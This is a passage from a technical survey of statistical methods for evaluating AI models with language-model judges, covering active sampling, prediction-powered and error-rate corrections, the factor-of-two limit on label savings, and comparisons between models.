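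Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing in uniform sampling. With an equal mix, no answer's chance of being labelled falls below half the uniform rate, so the same mistake moves the estimate by at most 1 point. In their experiments, active sampling did worse than uniform sampling when they trained the survey model on only 10 labelled people. When they retrained the model after every 100 responses, active sampling needed 30% to 35% fewer responses than uniform sampling.

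Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use the data to choose the mix of uniform and active sampling. They label an initial batch, use it to estimate where the errors are, and allow for that estimate being wrong. A poor estimate moves the rule towards uniform sampling. They tested the method on political bias, politeness and misinformation in text, using confidence scores that GPT-4o generated for its own labels. Ordinary active sampling often gave wide intervals, while the robust version was essentially never worse than either uniform or ordinary active sampling. The guarantee holds only in large samples, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to how much error the analyst allows for. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also address unreliable uncertainty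 scores, by learning a smooth rule that turns them into labelling probabilities.

Liu and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to all of these methods. When they set label shares from the judge's confidence, the error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, with changes ranging from a 50% fall to a 72% rise. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about the answers in the top-scoring bin, so the rule cut that bin from 25 labels to five, although people had accepted only 77% of those answers. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 tests, and making them more moderate lowered it in 20.

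The choice of baseline matters as much. Robust active sampling beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the simple score bins for only four. These tests used labels for a quarter of each pool, and all 19 systems answered the same 1,000 questions with the same judge, so they count as fewer than 19 independent results. The results still suggest that an evaluator should try score bins with equal labelling rates first. According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), whether a more selective policy helps depends on how large the cheap rater's errors are overall, how much the expensive ratings vary, and how unevenly the errors are spread across items, though only this last factor gives a reason to choose items individually.

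Using a pilot to decide where the labels should go can also make confidence intervals cover the true value too rarely, because the pilot's grades then affect both how many more labels a bin receives and how much weight those grades have in the final average. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the 19 systems, ordinary 95% intervals after such a pilot covered the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. Averaging the learned label shares with shares based on the judge's confidence gave a lower error than the confidence-based shares alone for 17 systems, but coverage was still only 88% to 94%.

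## How many expert labels a language-model judge can save

When unlabelled answers are plentiful, the share of expert labels a judge saves is roughly ρ², where ρ is the correlation between its scores and the expert labels. Saving half the labels therefore requires a correlation of about 0.71, which most automatic graders have not reached. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, a theorem shows that it cannot save more than half.

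### Automatic metrics before language-model judges

Evaluators of machine-written text long relied on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by the words it shares with a human-written reference. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) combined such metrics with human judgements to get an unbiased estimate at lower cost. Mani and colleagues note that, for a mean, the 2018 estimator is largely identical to PPI++, which appeared five years later.

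Crowdworkers provided 10,000 judgements. For summaries of news articles, they rated fluency, redundancy and overall quality on a three-point scale and edited each summary to improve it. For a question-answering task, they checked each answer against the source paragraphs. Adding automatic metrics reduced the number of human judgements needed for a given interval width by only 7% to 13%.

One cause was that the metrics correlated weakly with human judgements of individual answers. For one question-answering system, ROUGE's correlation was only 0.31. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5, often because they were worded differently from the reference. The correlation was much higher when Chaganty and colleagues compared average scores for whole systems, but the saving depends on the correlation across individual items.

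The other cause was noise in the human judgements. Let γ be the variance of different workers' judgements of the same item, divided by the variance of the average judgement between items. Let ρ be the metric's correlation with that average judgement. With plentiful unlabelled items, the metric multiplies the effective number of labels by

(1 + γ)/(1 + γ − ρ²)

For overall summary quality, γ was 1.00, so even a metric that matched the average judgement perfectly would have doubled the effective number of labels at most. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 would have added 14%, compared with 33% if workers had never disagreed. Measuring how much a summary had to be edited lowered γ to 0.36, which raises the largest possible gain from 2 times to 3.8 times as many effective labels. But an edit cost about $0.40 per summary, compared with about $0.15 for a rating, and the amount of editing measures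 something different from rated quality.

Chaganty and colleagues also simulated a perfect metric and got multiples from 2.4 to 7.3. These are probably too high, because they simulated the metric by averaging the two or three judgements of each item, including the one it had to predict. The ceiling implied by their own variance figures is between 1.8 and 3.8, depending on the question workers were asked.

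### The factor-of-two limit

A language-model judge can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, so it avoids ROUGE's main fault. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied the case where the model under evaluation is new and probably better than the judge. They proved that the judge can save at most half of the gold-standard labels.

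Experts and judge both grade pass or fail, and three numbers describe how their grades relate:

- b is the evaluated model's accuracy, the share of its answers that experts accept.
- p is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes.
- q is the share of unacceptable answers that the judge fails.

The judge agrees with the experts on a share bp + (1 − b)q of answers. The theorem assumes that this share is at least 0.5 and at most b. If a judge grades two-option questions by answering them itself, its agreement with the answer key equals its own accuracy, so the upper bound means that the judge is no more accurate than the model.

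With pass-or-fail verdicts, the efficiency bound already rules out beating the tuned estimate in large samples. Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method can beat it, at its best weight, in samples of any size. They treat b, p and q as unknowns and calculate how much information the n labelled pairs and the N extra verdicts carry about them. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimator, then equals the variance of the tuned estimate at its best weight. This result applies to methods that use only the grades of randomly chosen items, and not the content of the questions. Such methods can therefore multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), and the next step is to find the largest possible ρ².

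1. Let m = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q) be the judge's pass rate. Then ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)²/(m(1 − m)).
2. Hold the model's accuracy b and the disagreement rate d fixed, and change only how the disagreements split into wrong passes and wrong fails. This means moving q from 0 to 1 and adjusting p to match. The slope of ρ² is zero at two values of q. At one of them ρ is zero, which is a minimum, and the other does not lie between 0 and 1. The maximum must therefore be at q = 0 or q = 1.
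3. At q = 0 the judge passes every wrong answer. Its correlation with the experts is then negative, and ρ² never exceeds 1/9.
4. At q = 1 the judge fails every wrong answer, so all the disagreements are good answers that it also fails. The formula becomes ρ² = (1 − b)(b − d)/(b(1 − b + d)).
5. This rises as d falls. By assumption d is at least 1 − b, and putting d = 1 − b gives ρ² = 1 − 1/(2b). For any given b, this is at least as large as the value in step 3.
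6. The multiple 1/(1 − ρ²) is then 2b, which is below 2 because b is below 1.

Dorner and colleagues vary the agreement and its distance from b instead of holding b fixed, and also find that ρ² is at most one half. Holding b fixed makes the proof shorter and gives a sharper limit, which also appears in their more general proof. The multiple can approach two only for a nearly perfect model, and is at most 1.4 for a model that is 70% accurate.

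In the best case, the judge fails all of the model's wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. Every answer that passes is then right, but half of those that fail are also right, and only an expert can tell which.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate and a judge disagrees with the experts on 10% of the model's answers. Among 1,000 answers, the model gets 100 wrong and the judge misgrades 100. The next table shows how many expert labels you would need without the judge to match the precision of 200 expert labels plus unlimited judge grades.

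| Wrong answers the judge fails (of 100) | Right answers the judge fails (of 900) | ρ² | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.44 | 360 |
| 75 | 75 | 0.31 | 291 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 249 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.09 | 221 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 200 |

All five judges agree with the experts 90% of the time. The first reaches the limit of 2b = 1.8. The last passes every item and saves no expert labels.

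### What Dorner and colleagues measured

Their main experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the ten leading models on a public leaderboard in July 2024 and a few others. The judge answered each question itself and marked the evaluated model's answer correct if the two answers matched. The multiple stayed below two, and often well below, even when a stronger model such as GPT-4 judged a somewhat weaker one. It exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

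On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot responses, the multiple with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some of the six chatbots but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the multiple stayed below two even when the strongest model in the experiment judged the weakest. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects didn't help much. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the multiple didn't exceed two in any subject. When those two models judged GPT-4, the multiple exceeded two in six subjects for one judge and in one subject for the other.

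These figures are upper limits, because they assume unlimited judge grades and, as Mani and colleagues point out, an evaluator who knows the best weight exactly. On the other hand, a judge that reads a worked solution, rather than only comparing final answers, might spot a mistake it would have made itself.

### How far the limit reaches

The theorem has a version for judges that are better than the evaluated model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the model, the multiple is at most 2/ε, so a judge with half the model's error rate raises the limit from two to four. Their proof again gives a sharper limit if the model's accuracy stays in the formula:

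2b(1 − b)/d

Here d is the judge's disagreement rate, which must be no higher than 1 − b. The chatbot in the earlier examples is 70% accurate, and the good judge disagrees with experts on 13% of the chatbot's answers, so the limit is 3.2. The actual multiple is about 1.9, because the judge's mistakes are split between wrong passes and wrong fails.

The limit can also be much lower than two. Suppose a model answers two-option questions and gets right every question the judge gets right, plus some others. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge is wrong too and has chosen the same answer, since there is only one wrong option. The judge therefore marks all of the model's wrong answers as correct, and the only answers it marks as wrong are correct ones. Dorner and colleagues show that the multiple is then at most 1.125, and that it is only 1.01 when the judge is 80% accurate and the model is 90%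 accurate.

**Judges that solve the question themselves.** With more than two options, a judge's agreement can be higher than its own accuracy, because two wrong answers need not match. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge without an answer key as one that solves the question and passes whatever matches its own conclusion. Suppose it solves a share c of free-text questions, independently of whether the model does, and that two wrong answers never match. Then p = c and q = 1, and the multiple works out as

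(1 − bc)/(1 − c)

If the judge and the model are each 60% accurate, they agree on right answers often enough that the judge's verdict is correct 76% of the time. The theorem does not cover this case, because 76% is above 60%, but the multiple is still only 1.6.

How many expert labels a judge saves depends heavily on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose both solve the same 60% of questions. If their wrong answers always differ, a match proves that the answer is right, and the judge could replace the experts. But if they always give the same wrong answer, the judge passes everything and saves no expert labels. An evaluator can't tell from the judge's own test score which case is closer to the truth.

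**Reference answers and tools.** The theorem restricts the judge's agreement with the experts, however the judge achieves it. An answer key or a tool can push agreement above the model's accuracy, and then only the looser limit applies. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells, of which 20.4% were correct. With the answer key, Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, wrongly failed 16.6% of correct answers and wrongly passed 10.3% of incorrect ones. It therefore agreed with the computed ground truth about 88% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.68, which gives a multiple of 1.85. Without the key, neither this model nor a smaller one could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

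An answer key also makes human grading cheaper. In the validation for *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), annotators graded 1,200 answers by checking whether each matched the known answer. This often doesn't require an expert, so a language-model judge can save less.

Tasks where checking is easier than solving fall outside the theorem's main case, and they offer the largest savings. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of hard puzzles, and a judge that can run code disagrees with experts on 3% of the model's solutions. The judge can then multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most 16. If the judge's errors are half wrong passes and half wrong fails, the multiple is 8.3, so 200 expert labels would give about the same precision as 1,650 without the judge.

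Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give a probability, but only for the PPI++ estimate and only if the experts still grade pass or fail. They first recalibrate the judge by replacing each score with R, the share of answers with that score that experts accept. The variance in expert grades that R doesn't explain is the average of R(1 − R). They define soft agreement as the average probability that R gives to the expert's actual grade, and it equals one minus twice the unexplained variance. If soft agreement is no higher than b, ρ² is again at most 1 − 1/(2b).

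They tested this on MMLU, using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each model's answer. The probability always worked better than the verdict, and it raised the multiple slightly above two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge. For Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, the multiple stayed below two. If the experts grade on a scale, as they do for translations, the theorem doesn't apply, but the large-sample multiple is still 1/(1 − ρ²).

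The share of a panel's judges that pass an answer is a single graded score, so the same limit applies however many judges are added, unless the panel's soft agreement exceeds b. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work showing that correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, 32 judges are worth about three independent ones if the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.3.

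The theorem also leaves out estimators that accept some bias in return for less variance, and designs that choose which answers go to experts.

### Savings on translations

Gao and colleagues provide the broadest recent measurements, from six sets of machine translations made for the WMT competitions of 2022 to 2024. In each set, 11 to 17 systems translated the same 1,098 to 1,955 passages, and both people and 25 to 35 automatic metrics scored the translations. Most of the best metrics, such as MetricX and COMET, are models trained on earlier human ratings of translations. GEMBA, a language-model judge, prompts a GPT model for a score.

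The first three columns of figures show the share of human labels saved when comparing two systems, averaged over all pairs. The last column shows the share saved when scoring a single system, calculated as the square of the highest average correlation within systems.

| Translations | Best metric, comparing | GEMBA, comparing | BLEU, comparing | Best metric, one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | – | 1.3% | 29% |
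| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | – | 1.4% | 21% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | – | 0.5% | 32% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 16% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 10.1% | 6.2% | 1.6% | 17% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 6.9% | 4.3% | 32% |

In the best results, 200 labels are worth about 294 for one system but only about 246 for a comparison. GEMBA would save between 11% and 20% of the labels for one system, again less than the best trained metrics.

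The savings are predictions from the correlations, so Gao and colleagues checked them by resampling. For each pair of systems, they counted the labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with and without each metric. Across metrics, the predicted saving correlated with the number of labels actually saved at between 0.86 and 0.99. This is strong evidence that the predicted saving ranks metrics correctly, but it doesn't show that the percentages are exact.

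An evaluator could probably save more labels than this today, for two reasons. The GEMBA scores come from competitions held in 2023 and 2024, and current models may judge translations better. Gao and colleagues also don't separate disagreement between raters from real differences in quality, and under Chaganty and colleagues' formula, noisy human scores limit the saving even for a perfect metric.

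### Recent judges on other tasks

Published validations of judges rarely report how many labels the judge would save, but the saving can be calculated from the correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a judge with four legal experts on 50 generated appeal judgments. The table uses its rank correlations as if they were ordinary correlations, which is only approximately right. The table also includes the perovskite judge and the GPT-5.2 judge that Xu and Sun tested on human preferences between chatbots.

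| Task | Correlation | Effective sample size of 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Legal judgments: verdict | 0.77 | 491 |
| Legal judgments: reasoning | 0.71 | 403 |
| Legal judgments: use of the law | 0.63 | 332 |
| Legal judgments: facts | 0.45 | 252 |
| Perovskite questions, with answer key | 0.68 | 370 |
| Preferences between chatbots | 0.18 | 207 |

Results vary more between tasks than one would expect them to vary between leading judges. The legal figures are also very uncertain. With only 50 cases, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.86, and its multiple from 1.6 to 3.9.

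When a paper reports only Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, readers can use kappa as a cautious substitute for the correlation between the judge's and the experts' pass-or-fail grades. Kappa equals the correlation if the judge and the experts have the same pass rate, and is lower otherwise. For the perovskite judge, kappa is 0.673 and the correlation is 0.678.

Correlations that pool answers from several systems are more misleading. A judge can get a high pooled correlation by telling good systems from bad ones, which doesn't help to estimate the accuracy of one system. In the English–Chinese translations, the metric CometKiwi had a correlation with human scores of 0.635 across all systems, but an average of only 0.396 within a system. These figures suggest label savings of 40% and 16%, respectively. The perovskite correlation pools six systems and may be too high for the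 same reason.

According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), evaluators usually validate a language-model judge by collecting expert ratings on a convenience sample, reporting how well the judge agrees with them, and then discarding the ratings. If they drew the sample at random instead, they could use the ratings to correct the judge's scores.

### Evaluating the strongest models

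A laboratory that has just trained its best model often has no better model to judge it. Suppose the new model is 90% accurate on some task and the evaluator wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3 points. Without a judge, this takes about 384 expert labels. If the judge makes at least as many errors as the model, the limit of 1.8 means the evaluator still needs about 213 labels with the best possible judge, and about 300 with judges that have a more ordinary mix of errors. The savings can be much larger when a leading model judges a small, cheap one.

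The evaluator can try to make judging easier than answering by giving the judge references, tools or a narrower question. The format of the question may matter more than the choice of judge. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used strong models from one half-year to judge later models, and tested how well their judgements predicted the later models' performance. Switching between the three strongest judges changed the average squared error on a task by a median of 0.30, while switching between scoring answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs changed it by a median of 0.78. Both figures are changes in the error of predicting whole models' performance, so they do not convert into labels saved.

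### Judges that favour their own answers

Several studies that Dorner and colleagues cite have found that language models tend to rate their own outputs too highly. Adding the same amount to every score would not widen the interval, but a judge that grades pass or fail can be more generous only by passing answers it would otherwise have failed, and some of those answers are wrong.

Suppose the 90% accurate model has given 1,000 answers, and a neutral judge fails 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 40 of the 900 right ones. With this judge, 200 expert labels give about as much precision as 289 would without a judge. A judge that favours the model fails only 30 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. Its verdicts imply an accuracy of 95%, which the rectifier corrects to 90%, but the 200 labels then give only as much precision as about 234. The two judges agree with the experts almost equally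 often, on 92% and 91% of answers.

Dorner and colleagues show in an appendix that if a judge does better than chance, ρ² can't exceed the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If such a judge catches 30% of a model's mistakes, it can therefore increase the effective number of expert labels by a factor of at most 1.43. A model that grades its own multiple-choice answers against its own answer key passes all of them, so it catches no mistakes and saves no labels.

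Self-preference makes it riskier to reuse a rectifier from another model. The neutral judge above has an average error of zero. If the evaluator measured that error on a rival's answers and assumed it also held for the judge's own, the estimate would stay at 95%. Even without self-preference, a judge's errors depend on what it is grading. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated judges' error rates on comparisons between recent chatbots, including Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that the rates varied substantially across settings.

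## Choosing between prediction-powered and error-rate corrections when scoring and comparing models

The error-rate correction is an older way to correct a judge's pass rate when grades are pass or fail. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen developed it in 1978 to estimate the prevalence of a disease from a screening test that sometimes gives wrong results. It also works for a judge because wrong grades distort the pass rate in the same way that wrong test results distort the share of positive tests.

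### Correcting a score with the judge's error rates

Two rates describe the judge. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that it passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers that it passes. If the chatbot's accuracy is θ, then

pass rate = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (pass rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

The good judge from earlier sections has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%. It passes 69% of the unlabelled answers, so the corrected accuracy is (69 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 70%.

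The first formula also shows that raw scores understate the gaps between models. With this judge, the pass rate rises by only 0.7 points for every point of accuracy, so a true gap of 5 points looks like 3.5. A chatbot that is 90% accurate gets a raw score of 83%, and one that is 30% accurate gets 41%.

Dividing by TPR − FPR restores the gap, but it magnifies every error in the numerator. A one-point error in the good judge's pass rate becomes 1.4 points. The poor judge passes 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, so the same error becomes 10 points. With 200 expert grades, the estimated difference between the poor judge's two rates has a standard error of 7.7 points. The estimate is negative in about one sample in ten, and a higher pass rate then implies a lower accuracy. If the two rates are equal, the pass rate doesn't depend on accuracy, so it can't be used to estimate accuracy.

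The variance has one term for each of the three estimated quantities:

Var(estimate) = [m(1 − m)/N + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₊ + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₋]/(TPR − FPR)²

Here m is the pass rate, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of labelled answers that the experts accept and reject. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a 95% interval from this formula. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, the method adds one pass and one fail to the counts behind each error rate, adds about two of each to the unlabelled verdicts, and shifts the centre slightly. For the good judge, the interval runs from 63.0% to 76.8%, slightly wider than the classical interval of 63.6% to 76.4%.

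### Why the prediction-powered interval is narrower

If the labelled set is a random sample, the variance of the error-rate correction simplifies to

(Var(Y)/n) × (1 + r − ρ²)/ρ²

The effective sample size is therefore nρ²/(1 + r − ρ²), which is exactly n less than that of the tuned estimate. The difference arises because the error-rate correction uses the experts' grades only to estimate the judge's error rates, and doesn't use the share of the chatbot's answers that the experts accepted (140 of 200). In large samples, the tuned estimate is equivalent to averaging that 70% with the error-rate-corrected estimate, each weighted by its precision.

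The table compares half-widths, in percentage points, for 200 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled items. For the rare-harm judge, a positive is a harmful conversation.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Classical | Error-rate correction | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 20% | 6.4 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Generous | 94% | 40% | 6.4 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Poor | 60% | 50% | 6.4 | 69.0 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
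| Rare harm | 90% | 5% | 1.9 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

A large difference between the two rates does not guarantee a narrow interval. The rare-harm judge has the largest difference of the four, but the harm rate being measured is only 2%, so a small error in the judge's false-positive rate shifts the estimate by a large fraction of that rate.

In the formula above, Lee and colleagues' correction beats the classical estimate, which uses the same labels for human-only evaluation, only if ρ² exceeds (1 + r)/2. This requires a correlation above about 0.71 when unlabelled items are plentiful. Lee and colleagues state the condition in terms of error rates. A judge that is equally reliable on good and bad answers must be right more than 85.4% of the time when the model being scored is 50% accurate, and the condition is harder to meet at any other model accuracy. If the judge is right 90% of the time,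 the correction helps only for models whose accuracy is between 17% and 83%.

They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbot responses. None met the condition, but GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval, a different set of comparisons. The factor-of-two limit makes the condition impossible to meet when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, because ρ² is then always below one half. Someone who evaluates a frontier model and has a random labelled set therefore gains nothing from the error-rate correction.

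*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares all these estimators with the efficiency bound. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the tuned estimate and maximum likelihood both reach the bound. Maximum likelihood chooses the accuracy, TPR and FPR that make all the observed grades most probable. The paper also proves that the untuned estimate has smaller variance than the error-rate correction whenever TPR exceeds FPR, unless the judge is perfect.

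Its simulations used 2,000 items, of which 1%, 5% or 10% had human labels, and judges that were right 60%, 70% or 80% of the time on each kind of answer. All the corrected intervals had roughly the intended coverage. Tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than untuned ones. With the 60% judge, error-rate intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned ones. The large-sample formula gives a smaller ratio, √(1 + r)/ρ, which is about 5 for a model that is 50% accurate and 8 or 9 for one that is 10% accurate. The simulated ratio is probably larger because the estimated rates nearly coincide in some samples.

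The same paper then tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with 10% of the votes as labels and GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for the tuned estimate, 35 to 44 for the untuned one and 76 to 96 for the error-rate correction. A classical interval from the 41 to 49 votes in each labelled set would be about 23 to 26 points wide, so leaving the judge out would apparently have been the best choice in this test.

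### When the labelled answers have a different share of good ones

In practice, the error-rate correction has the advantage of not using the share of good answers in the labelled set, so that share doesn't have to match the one among the answers being scored. Lee and colleagues point out that evaluators often build a calibration set to study a judge's mistakes, then keep it fixed while the models under test change.

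Suppose the experts graded 200 answers picked from an archive, 100 good and 100 bad, and the chatbot under test is 70% accurate. The good judge passes 90 of the good answers and 20 of the bad ones, which is 55% of the set. At the same rates, it passes 69% of the chatbot's answers.

| Method | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experts' grades alone | 50% |
| Tuned | 60% |
| Untuned | 64% |
| Error-rate correction | 70% |

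The bias of the untuned estimate is 1 − (TPR − FPR) times the 20-point gap between the two sets, here 30% of the gap. The bias of the tuned estimate is about half the gap, because a smaller weight leaves the estimate closer to the experts' 50%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a weight of 1/(TPR − FPR) removes the bias entirely and makes the prediction-powered estimate equal to the error-rate correction. For the good judge, that weight is 1.43, about twice the tuned weight.

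In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, 50% of the test answers were always correct, while the share of correct answers in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Only the error-rate correction stayed unbiased. That result depends on the judge having the same TPR and FPR in both sets, which Dell and Rambachan call measurement stability. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test, the evaluator doesn't need that assumption and should use the tuned estimate.

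An archive also lets the evaluator choose how many good and bad answers to include. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, such as ten of each, then adding labels for whichever rate contributes more to the variance. For the generous judge, the best mix reduces the half-width from 8.6 points to 8.0, but the interval is still wider than the classical one.

The correction extends to more than two grades, but the analyst must then estimate how often the judge gives each possible grade to papers of each true grade. On a six-point scale, that means 30 separate rates instead of two. In a simulation with 200 labels, a judge that avoided extreme grades put 312 of 1,000 papers in a category that truly held 250, and the correction reduced that count to 265.

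### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

With few labels, estimated error rates can be badly wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood but limits how far these rates can vary. It first uses the labelled set to compute a 75% credible interval for the TPR and another for the FPR. Each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the data and a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. A search then finds the failure rate, TPR and FPR that best fit all the grades, keeping the TPR and FPR within their intervals.

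For example, if a judge passes 13 of 14 good answers and 1 of 6 bad ones, the 75% intervals are 78% to 96% for the TPR and 9% to 43% for the FPR. They narrow automatically with more labels. A true rate can easily fall outside its interval, which biases the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept this bias in return for less variance.

The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with alternatives that treat all items alike. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence and estimates separate rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest baseline. The gains were largest when labels were fewest. These gains apply to point estimates, and the bias can still lower an interval's coverage.

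The limits come from the same labels as the estimate, so they add no information about the judge. Outside knowledge could add a lot. If the evaluator knew the good judge's two rates exactly, 10,000 verdicts would give a half-width of 1.3 points with no new expert grades. But if the assumed FPR was 20% and the real one was 25%, the estimate would be 2.1 points too high, which is more than the half-width. Ranges from several earlier studies of the same judge would be safer than a single assumed value.

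### Comparing two models on the same questions

Often the evaluator wants to know which of two models is better. If both answer the same questions, the question's difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels in the difference. For each question, let D be the expert's grade for model A minus the grade for model B, and let d be the same difference between the judge's grades. The tuned estimate of the difference uses D and d in place of Y and f. At the best weight, its variance is

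(Var(D)/n) × (1 − ρ_D²/(1 + r))

where ρ_D is the correlation between D and d.

Suppose chatbot A is 70% accurate and chatbot B is 75% accurate. Both are right on 62% of questions, only A on 8%, only B on 13%, and neither on 17%. Then Var(D) = 0.21 − 0.05² = 0.2075. Experts grade both chatbots' answers to 200 questions, and the good judge grades both answers to another 10,000. Assume the judge's mistakes on the two answers are independent.

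| Design | Half-width for the difference |
|---|---|
| Experts only, different questions for each chatbot | 8.7 points |
| Experts only, same questions | 6.3 points |
| Same questions, judge at full weight | 6.8 points |
| Same questions, judge at the best weight | 5.2 points |

The good judge narrows the untuned interval for each chatbot's own score but widens the untuned interval for the difference. The slope from regressing D on d is 0.45, below the 0.51 needed to narrow the interval. The correlation also falls, from 0.69 for A's score to 0.56 for the difference, because the true differences are small and the judge's mistakes on both answers add up. If the judge tends to misgrade both answers to the same question in the same direction, those mistakes cancel and the correlation is higher.

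Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is a much weaker test than checking whether the interval for their difference excludes zero. Experts alone would give half-widths of 6.4 and 6.0 points for the two chatbots, so the estimates would have to differ by more than 12 points before the intervals separated. The interval for the difference excludes zero once they differ by more than 6.3 points. For several models, *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the whole covariance matrix of the prediction-powered scores. The variance of the difference between any two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance.

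A classifier can also supply the predictions used to evaluate it. In a test of five image classifiers, each one's stated confidence in its answer served as the prediction of whether that answer was right. This raised the effective sample size by about 50%.

### Borrowing error rates from another model

An evaluator who has labels for an established model may want to compare a new model with it without paying for more labels. The error-rate correction appears to allow this. If the TPR and FPR are the same for both models, the FPR cancels from the numerator, and the estimated difference is the difference in pass rates divided by TPR − FPR.

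If the judge treats the two models differently, the new model's score is off by

[θ × (difference in TPR) + (1 − θ) × (difference in FPR)]/(TPR − FPR)

The top line is the extra share of answers that the judge passes only because they come from the new model, and the bottom line uses the borrowed rates. Suppose two chatbots are both 70% accurate, but the second one's mistakes are more persuasive, so the good judge passes 30% of its wrong answers instead of 20%. The second chatbot's pass rate is then 3 percentage points higher, which the correction turns into an apparent lead of 4.3 points. With 10,000 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.0 points, so an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the second chatbot is better.

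Fiedler found errors of this kind, and much larger ones, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and two judges read the models' reasoning with the final answer removed. A random third of the questions served as the labelled set. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's on the biology questions, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

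| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw grades | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Error-rate correction, Qwen's rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned, same number of labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
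| Tuned, twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

Both judges passed about 98% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. The raw grades therefore ranked Gemma below Qwen, although Gemma was the better model, and correcting with the borrowed rates roughly doubled the error. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave intervals too wide to use, because both judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

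The tuned estimates have the right sign, but three of their four intervals miss the true difference. This is probably partly bad luck, since all the results come from one random split of 717 questions. With a weak judge, the tuned estimate stays close to the result from the labelled set alone, which may have favoured Gemma by chance.

On the mathematics questions, the true difference between the two models was only +0.3 points. The judges were more accurate there and seemed to make similar errors on both models, yet the borrowed rates still gave estimated differences of −8.9 and −5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero. The tuned estimates were within about 1.2 points of the true difference, and their intervals contained it.

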